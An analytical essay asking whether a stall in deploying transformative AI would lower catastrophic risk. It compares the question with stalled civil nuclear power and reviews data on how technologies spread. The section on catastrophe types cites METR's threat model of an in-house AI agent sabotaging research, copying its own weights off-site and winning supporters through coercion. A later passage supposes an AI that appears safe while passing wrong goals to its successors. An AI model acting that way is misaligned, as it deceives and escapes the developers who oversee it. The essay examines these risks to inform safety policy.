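# If transformative AI exists but is not widely deployed: what happens to catastrophic risk

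## What does it mean for AI deployment to stall?

A deployment stall is a lasting state in which people use an existing technology far less than they technically could, as happened with civil nuclear power in many countries. Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is widely used. It could exist for years while cost, regulation, liability, public opposition or its makers' caution keeps most people and institutions from using it. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes disagree about whether such a stall would make the world safer, partly because people use the word "deployment" for several quite different events.

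### Building, releasing, spreading

An AI model has to be built before it can be deployed. Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers spend weeks or months running text, images and other data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then train it further for particular kinds of task, test it, and connect it to tools such as web search. The capability then exists, even if nobody outside the company has used the model.

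Deciding to build a model is separate from deciding how widely to release it. Companies usually start with internal deployment, which means using the model inside the company that built it, including for AI research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes weeks or months of in-house testing and refinement before a possible public release. Limited release gives access only to chosen outside organisations, such as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Public release gives access to anyone who pays or signs up, usually with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. A developer can also publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model afterwards, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily.

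One model can fall under two of these headings at once. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Diffusion follows release. It is the spread of a technology across users, firms and countries, and the growing depth of its use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan uses a sequence from the study of innovation. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as people who make simple apps for themselves, and continues as people adapt what they do to what the product allows.

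How deeply organisations use AI matters as much as how many use it. A law firm counts as an AI user whether two trainees polish their emails with a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its whole document review around AI agents. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests before release than in practical work. So a very capable model can be on sale and still be little used.

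The usual order of these steps is not technically necessary. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, proposes partly reversing it, so that a developer whose model can nearly or fully automate AI research would release the model to the public before using it for research in-house.

### The same model, stalled in two places

AI deployment can stall through withheld release, where outsiders cannot get the best models, or through slow adoption, where the models are on sale but few organisations use them deeply.

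Heron is a hypothetical model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as a good professional team and do most of an AI researcher's daily work. Its developer finishes it in January.

Suppose the developer withholds Heron from the public. Its three thousand employees use Heron every day, while the public has to wait until October for anything as good. The company's researchers run more experiments than their rivals, and its security staff know about holes in other people's software that the owners have not found. University researchers cannot study how Heron fails, and criminals cannot use it for extortion unless they steal a copy. The developer's management decides who can use Heron and for what, perhaps under government oversight.

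Now suppose that Heron goes on sale in February but many customers are slow to adopt it. A hospital's lawyers cannot settle who would be liable for Heron's mistakes. A bank runs a pilot project for a year and then runs another. The local water utility has nobody who could set it up. Meanwhile, anyone who wants Heron can buy a subscription, including the university group, a hundred start-ups and the gang, and use it as far as the safeguards allow. The gang has no procurement process to delay it. Under slow adoption, the people who use the capability are those keen and skilled enough to do so, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be careful. The utility may end up defending itself without Heron against attackers who use it.

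These two stories could look much the same in economic statistics, since in both most firms work roughly as they did before. They differ in the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. People often state this gap in months. For Heron, it is nine months under withheld release and one month under slow adoption. But months are a rough unit, because the pace of research can change. If Heron doubles the speed of its developer's research, a nine-month delay covers twice as much improvement as before, so the capability gap grows even though the delay stays the same.

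A short delay is not a stall. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Six weeks of testing looks like ordinary caution. The point at which testing becomes withholding is a matter of judgement, but AI changes so much from month to month that a year may be long enough to count as a lasting delay.

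The two stalls can also occur together. A company may keep its best model to itself while customers make little use of the weaker one it sells. Withholding a model can stall deployment only until another developer releases an equally good one, either as a paid service or with open weights.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

Misuse occurs when people use AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological attacks. It could arise mainly once a limited or public release gives outsiders access to the model, although a thief or a malicious employee could misuse it earlier. In 2025, several developers released new models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still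 holds such novices back.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. This could happen at any point from training onwards, even if the system is never released. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives examples in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). An AI agent used inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own parameters to hardware the company does not control, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR points out that testing before release does not catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. It compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

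Extreme power concentration means that one person or a small group uses AI to gain power that no other institution can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate section on it among the emerging risks. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, break it into three components: an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the new arrangement so that nobody can contest or reverse it. One way they list to acquire this power is "asymmetric software access", where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems. The harm could therefore begin at internal deployment, as soon as one group has a model that others lack. It could also follow wide use if a single developer captures almost all of the economic benefit.

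Extreme power concentration requires all three components. A company with a nine-month lead and no wish to dominate anyone meets only part of the first, so withholding a release at most creates an opportunity for such concentration.

### Two hypotheses

According to one hypothesis, fewer uses of AI mean fewer ways to cause disaster. An AI agent is less able to black out a power grid if nobody has connected it to the grid, and someone planning a poisoning can't get help from a model that only its developer can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "systemic risks" for harms that come from wide use itself. Its main examples are disrupted labour markets and people's weakened ability to make their own choices. A stall of either kind would reduce these risks almost by definition.

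*Beware delaying public deployment* argues mostly for the other side but concedes several points to this view. An AI would need more capability to seize power from inside a company than after a public release. Holding back the first models with a real chance of enabling catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk in the short term. A large gap between internal and public models might even help defenders, if they got the better models first. Public release also gives rival developers a research tool and outputs on which to train their own models (distillation), which brings more powerful AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing.

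The competing hypothesis is that the capability remains and only its distribution narrows. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will first go to work inside the companies developing them. *Beware delaying public deployment* traces what could follow:

1. A company uses a new model in-house to do AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor.
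2. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If that model had the wrong goals, or served only a few people, so may the successor.
3. When the company finally considers releasing a successor capable of taking over, it is probably too late to intervene. The AI may be able to appear safe, competitors press the company to release, and the AI or a thief may get a copy out regardless.

While this goes on, the public learns about new capabilities late, outside safety researchers have weaker systems to study, and fewer defenders can use the best tools. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow development and internal deployment. Its writer thinks limited release misses most of the benefits of public release, but holds all these views tentatively and is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good.

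The risk during a stall depends heavily on whether development continues. If companies keep training stronger models and using them in-house, counting only outside uses misses much of the danger. If they stop because they have too few customers to fund the work, there may be no powerful successor to worry about. The argument about successors that the public never sees applies when companies withhold release, but it applies poorly to slow adoption, where anyone can buy and examine the model but fewer people make serious use of it.

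### The situation in late 2026

AI deployment has not stalled overall. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI tools, and by September 2026 OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). But the strongest models are used only by the companies that made them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some question whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." However, Anthropic described one unreleased model, "Model 2", as one of many exploratory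 versions that it never intended to release, although its staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

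## What happened to nuclear risk when civil nuclear power stalled?

Civil nuclear power gives some evidence about these two hypotheses, because much of the West stopped building reactors while governments kept their nuclear weapons. Patel (2018), an editor at *POWER* magazine, reports that American utilities planned about 230 power reactors and cancelled more than 100. No new reactor construction began in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

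The stall was in starting new reactors, and it was regional. Reactors already under way kept opening, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 4.5% in 1973 to 12.5% in 1978 (Energy Information Administration, *Annual Energy Review 2007*) and later reached about 20%. China had almost no nuclear electricity in the early 1990s, but by 2025 its nuclear output was 62% of the United States' (Pielke 2026, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*).

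### Why American utilities stopped building

Cost was a large part of the reason civil nuclear power stalled, and researchers disagree about where the cost came from. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors built worldwide. It uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. These costs rose rapidly in the United States and much more mildly in many other countries, and in some countries and periods they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

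American reactor construction costs began rising well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which people usually blame for the rise. Costs went up by 190% across the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before 1979, according to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times those of reactors finished earlier, and median building times 2.2 times as long, according to Pielke, citing the paper by Lovering and colleagues.

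Costs were already climbing before the accident, so the 2.8 can't be attributed to the accident alone. The later reactors would probably have cost more anyway. Costs also varied widely between reactors. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, summarised the paper in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which cites St. Lucie-2 in Florida. That reactor took just six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Some post-accident plants cost more than three times that.

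In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected the optimistic conclusion almost entirely. They argued that leaving out interest hides the main consequence of slow building, since a utility pays interest for every extra year. They also said the French data left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. The only country whose costs clearly fell in the modern era was South Korea, where the numbers came from the national nuclear utility and nobody had audited them independently.

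I find these objections hard to dismiss on cost, but the two camps agree on more than the tone suggests.

 

Koomey and his co-authors accept that the accident raised costs through new safety rules and longer building times. But they argue that the industry was already in trouble, because 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities announced in the second half of 1974 that they were deferring about half of all nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they had cut their forecasts of electricity demand.

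*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines why nuclear plants cost more to build than expected. Engineers usually expect repeat plants to be cheaper than the first. They express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles, and published estimates for reactors range from 1% to 10%. From 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated a rate of minus 115%, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Individual designs could still have become cheaper, so they checked the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

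They then split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. "Soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site, caused over half of the rise. Indirect costs as a whole, which include engineering offices, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72%.

Much of this work arose because regulators often applied new rules to half-finished plants. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study in which construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and nearly six more redoing work. Drawing on Eash-Gates and colleagues, the paper attributes at least 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988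 to regulation. Some of the new rules were reasonable. For example, early designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

Public support for nuclear power also fell. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it; immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again. Television covered the accident heavily, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. Many warnings that an AI accident could cause a similar backlash draw on this episode. However, utilities had begun deferring and cancelling reactors years before the polls moved, so the backlash is a poor explanation for the start of the stall.

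Liability is also a poor explanation. Congress had dealt with it in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. The original limit was $560 million, of which private insurers covered the first $60 million and the federal government the rest. Congress later raised the cap and replaced the government's share with payments from all reactor operators after a serious accident. Investors therefore knew the limit of their exposure, and the public carried the risk of any damage beyond it. The cap helped the industry get started, but it did not lower construction costs.

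### The warheads followed their own path

Cancelling reactors removed the risk of accidents at those reactors but had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. When American construction starts dried up in 1977, the world's stockpile of warheads was still growing, and it peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). By far the largest part of the later reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War, when American reactor building had been dormant for more than a decade.

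*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the global total at 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The number of usable warheads is now increasing again. Interest in nuclear power is also increasing, but that is no reason to infer that one causes the other.

The number of nuclear-armed states did not track reactor orders either. There were six at the time of the accident, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, but not India, which had tested a device in 1974. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* records that South Africa secretly built six weapons between 1979 and 1989 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Pakistan and North Korea built weapons and kept them, and there are now nine nuclear-armed states, including India.

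Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made about 97% of the more than 125,000 nuclear warheads built since 1945. Both countries had the bomb before 1954, when the Soviet Union became the first to connect a power reactor to a grid, and neither needed electricity customers to pay for its arsenal.

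### Do power reactors lead to bombs?

A stall in civil nuclear power could still have reduced nuclear risk by keeping reactors away from countries that would have used them to get weapons. A power programme trains nuclear scientists, its reactors produce plutonium, and it gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment for enriching uranium or for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

Miller (2017) tested the link between nuclear power and weapons programmes against the historical record in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Twenty-eight countries, including Japan, Sweden, Ukraine and both Germanys, had power reactors in operation or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued weapons. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons after 1954, only five had begun a power programme first (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and only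 Argentina had a reactor running when it began pursuing weapons.

Miller then compared rates, treating each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation. The last two rows of the table cover only countries that were already pursuing weapons.

| Comparison | Without an energy programme | With an energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
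| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Share of weapons programmes that succeeded | 37.5% (3 of 8) | 44% (4 of 9) |
| The same, if North Korea counts as having an energy programme | 28.5% | 50% |

Three of these four rows fit the conventional worry. The second fits Miller's argument least well, because the risk is more than twice as high with an energy programme and the difference is close to statistical significance (p = 0.10). But 0.51% of 780 observations is only about four weapons programmes. One was Iran's, which began while work on its power reactor was suspended, and without Iran the result is no longer close to significance.

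Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes weapons easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for such differences. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven models, but Miller could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In the model that used the broadest measure of an energy programme and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven in the same model.

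There are too few cases to show that power reactors are harmless, and Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power. But the tests make a large effect on proliferation look unlikely, and if reactors added little to proliferation, cancelling them probably prevented little of it.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and reached the opposite conclusion. Countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they faced security threats. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Fuhrmann's agreements cover research, training and materials, and more than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Both conclusions could be right if weapons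 programmes benefit from the knowledge but gain little from the power stations. In that case, a stall in building power stations would not slow the more dangerous spread of knowledge.

Miller gives a political explanation for the weak link between nuclear power and weapons proliferation. A power programme is public, buys regularly from foreign firms and usually comes with international inspections, so a weapons effort alongside it is easier to detect. Other countries can also threaten to cut off supplies the programme depends on. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries were running nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

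Countries that wanted to avoid this scrutiny could pursue weapons without power stations. Israel secretly built a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant with French help. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely without outsiders noticing. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's progress partly because analysts expected it to rely on a power reactor. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and thought that success by the 1990s would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor.

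### Who was left supplying reactors

If inspections and trade restrain weapons programmes, it matters which countries supply the reactors and fuel. *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a policy brief by Miller, argues that the decline of the American nuclear industry is weakening this restraint. In Miller's view, the threat of losing American nuclear supplies is an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons today. The United States has less leverage over a country that buys its reactors and fuel from Russia.

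The other suppliers have accepted the same basic rules, and Miller thinks those rules have worked fairly well. The worry is how firmly these suppliers will apply them. China exported enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology to Algeria, Iran and Pakistan, and in the 1980s it gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Russia has a strong record overall, but it has scaled back some of its advocacy against proliferation as relations with the United States have worsened. Miller does not point to a country that got the bomb because American firms had lost market share, so this warning about lost leverage is not yet based on an observed failure.

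Reactor construction has shifted to Chinese and Russian designs. The International Energy Agency's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025) reports that of the 52 reactors on which construction had started worldwide since 2017, 25 were of Chinese design and 23 of Russian design. Four suppliers hold more than 99% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and Russia alone has 40%.

The Western stall doesn't explain all of this. Half of the reactors now under construction are in China, which would probably have built many of them whatever American utilities did. The market wasn't open and competitive before the stall, either. American officials wrote in 1957 of their country's "preeminence" in peaceful nuclear technology and planned to use it to get other countries to accept safeguards. So the stall seems to have helped move a concentrated market from one set of suppliers to another.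 Whether that made the world more dangerous depends on how one judges the new suppliers, but the countries that stopped building lost much of their influence over the outcome.

### The deaths from burning coal instead

Stopping a technology also does harm if people replace it with something worse. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from European power stations caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 2.8 from gas. Their figure for nuclear power, including accidents, was below 0.1.

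If the United States had built 100 more one-gigawatt reactors and run them at 60% of capacity, which was typical around 1980, they would have produced about 526 terawatt-hours a year. Pollution from generating all of that electricity with coal instead would have killed about 13,000 people a year, and with gas about 1,500. But utilities cancelled many reactors because they no longer expected to need the electricity. If they needed only half of it and generated that with coal, the pollution would have killed about 6,400 people a year, or nearly 130,000 over two decades.

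This estimate is rough because it applies European death rates to American power stations and relies on a guess about the share that utilities replaced with coal. It also leaves out climate change. Still, even the lowest of these figures is more than a thousand deaths a year, while nobody was injured at Three Mile Island. People who judged the stall only by the risk of reactor accidents would have missed its largest measurable harm.

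### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this carries over to AI. People can leave a working technology underused for decades, as much because of finance and changing rules as because of the technology itself. A stall reduces the risks that come from use, but it can leave a dangerous capability elsewhere untouched. Miller's work also suggests a less obvious drawback of a stall, because ordinary commercial use gives outsiders something to inspect and something to withhold. In this respect, a model used only by its developer is more like Israel's secret reactor than an inspected power station.

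The economics of AI are very different, though. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, and the next pair would again cost billions. Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, although running many copies takes a lot of chips. Someone who steals a model's parameters also has the finished model, without the construction that a stolen reactor design would still require. The expense of each new reactor did much to stall nuclear power, but expense would do far less to hold back AI once a developer had published an equally capable open-weight model.

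AI is also harder to inspect. A power reactor is a large building that needs regular deliveries of fuel, which inspectors can account for. Large data centres are easy to spot as well, so a government could form a fair idea of a company's computing power. But it can't see from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a more powerful model. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem with small enrichment plants, which are much easier to hide than reactors.

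Governments owned the warheads and built them in military programmes with their own budgets, which is probably why the power industry's troubles made so little difference to the arsenals. With AI, the model that writes a bank's software may also be able to break into it, and the private company that owns the model uses some of the bank's payments to fund the next one. A stall that cut this income could slow dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. However, an AI company that withholds a model still has it, along with any dangerous capabilities, whereas nuclear utilities never had bombs.

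The difference that worries me most is that AI can help to improve itself.

Warheads do not help design new warheads, so having a large arsenal in 1986 did not automatically make a country better at making weapons. Nuclear history therefore has no precedent for an AI developer whose in-house models help build their successors while wider deployment is stalled.

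## How quickly do technologies spread, and how far has AI spread?

It was obvious when American utilities stopped starting new reactors. A stall in AI use would be harder to spot, because most technologies spread slowly even without any particular obstacle. Recognizing a stall requires a rough idea of the normal pace and a measure of how far AI has spread.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists usually begin with the share of possible users who have taken up a technology. Over time this share tends to trace a stretched-out S. At first there are few users, so there are few people to learn from. Growth is fastest in the middle, when there are plenty of users to copy and plenty of non-users left to persuade, and it tails off once only the reluctant remain. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

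A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling that share approaches, t₀ is the date when it reaches half that ceiling, and r determines how fast the share grows. The ratio of current users to those who will adopt later, A/(K − A), grows by a factor of e^r every year. Suppose 20 firms in 100 use AI, all 100 eventually will, and r is 0.5. The ratio is 20 to 80, or 0.25. A year later it is 0.41, which means about 29 firms use AI.

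Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve famous in 1957 with a study of hybrid maize, and *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* calls it characteristic of traditional adoption measures. The curve works well for measuring whether people use a technology, but badly for measuring how much they use it. The share of households with a telephone can't pass 100%, but the number of calls can keep rising long after every household has one. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes depth of use.

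Comparisons between countries therefore need two numbers. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. A longer lag shifts the country's curve of use over time to the right. The intensity of use is how much people there use the technology once it arrives, and lower intensity shifts the whole curve down. In *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, the curves for landline calls, measured relative to the size of each economy, have roughly the same shape for the United States, Japan, Malawi and Burkina Faso, but are shifted sideways and up or down.

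### Shorter lags, shallower use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer digital and energy technologies, bringing the total to 31, and found an average lag of 41 years. Both averages include countries that adopted very late, so they are a poor guide to how long adoption takes in the inventing country.

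In a sample of 25 major technologies and 139 countries, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries had moved closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. Differences in adoption timing explain a significant part of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain its growth in the twentieth. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper puts average intensity in developing economies at 53% of that in advanced ones.

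*Five Facts* seems to contradict this, since it found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year. Both findings can be true if lagging countries slowly catch up on each technology, but each new technology opens a wider gap than the last.

AI has cut the first of these two numbers to almost nothing in much of the world, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a new chatbot the day it is released. Microsoft's count of AI users measures arrival, not how much each person does with AI. Past technologies suggest that this differs greatly between a typical user in Malawi and one in Japan. Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in very similar order from one technology to the next, so the countries that use AI least will probably be those that used earlier technologies least. Depth of use may matter for national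 power too. According to Fortune (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that leadership comes more from absorbing technology than from inventing it.

### Why factories waited for electricity

Depth of use can lag in rich countries too, and the electric motor is the usual example. The economist Paul David found that the productivity benefits of electrification took decades to appear in full. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread, but their benefits did not show up in productivity statistics.

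Factory owners had practical reasons for switching to electricity slowly. Steam-powered factories lined up their machines along shafts driven by one big engine. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around production lines. That also meant changing how managers controlled the work, giving workers more autonomy, and hiring and training people differently. No manual existed, so firms in different industries had to experiment.

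A survey of factories during those decades would have shown that electricity was spreading, but not that most of the benefit had yet to arrive. Many firms that now "use AI" may be in the same position, having added a chatbot without reorganizing their work around it.

### The argument about AI's speed limits

David's history is one of the main supports for *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the underlying methods improve very fast, and they give two main reasons.

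Safety is one reason AI can spread slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is hard.

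The other is organisational change. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down anywhere, so an AI system cannot simply read it. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to go through its own cycle of trial and correction, and privacy rules limit how much firms can learn from one another's data. (Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience against misuse is a separate argument, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* makes clear.)

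*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, is the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project regards these examples as holdovers from the 2010s, when a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions and train its staff before anyone could use such a tool. A doctor can now use a language model without any of that, by typing a treatment plan into a phone and asking what is missing, with or without the hospital's permission. The group therefore thinks that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and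 that looking at the most cautious ones gives the wrong answer.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to compare generative AI with the personal computer, which was expensive. It suggests smartphones, search and social media as better comparisons, all of which took off in years rather than decades.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI products now reach people instantly, but argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and that removing this one delay probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They note that nearly a year after OpenAI put its first "thinking" models into ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then took roughly another year to reach 200 million. This second example is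 weaker evidence now, because OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

The two sides give very different figures for how many doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both studies are now old, and they presumably asked different doctors different questions, since doctors' behaviour alone can hardly explain a sixfold difference.

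AI could plausibly speed up its own adoption to a modest degree. An AI agent can do some of the work that slows adoption, such as connecting two pieces of software, writing a training course for staff or drafting the paperwork a regulator wants. It can't accept legal liability or persuade a hospital board to trust it. The AI Futures Project goes much further and forecasts that AI developers with superintelligent systems will use them to reduce bureaucratic delays. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that the obstacles are outside the AI system, so improving the system won't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

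Much of the disagreement is about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI developers, governments and armed forces, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe the economy at large. Developers face almost none of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital, because they know the technology well and few regulations stop them from using it in-house. Both accounts could be right, and a stall is potentially dangerous because AI could spread quickly among developers while spreading slowly through the rest of the economy.

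Ordinary users have so far adopted generative AI in the usual way, according to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) in the newsletter How to Think About Technology. Enthusiasts show what is possible, others try it, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to pick up.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts. The figure jumped to about 18% almost immediately, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

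The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It then rose faster, reaching 21.7% in the survey period ending on 28 June and 24.6% in the one ending on 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

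Following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October. It began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first two results under this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have had little effect.

Other counts are far higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of workers and a survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added for winter 2025–26. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds payment records from the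 company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| What the figure measures | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers using generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workforce employed at firms that use language models, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 54% | Allen |
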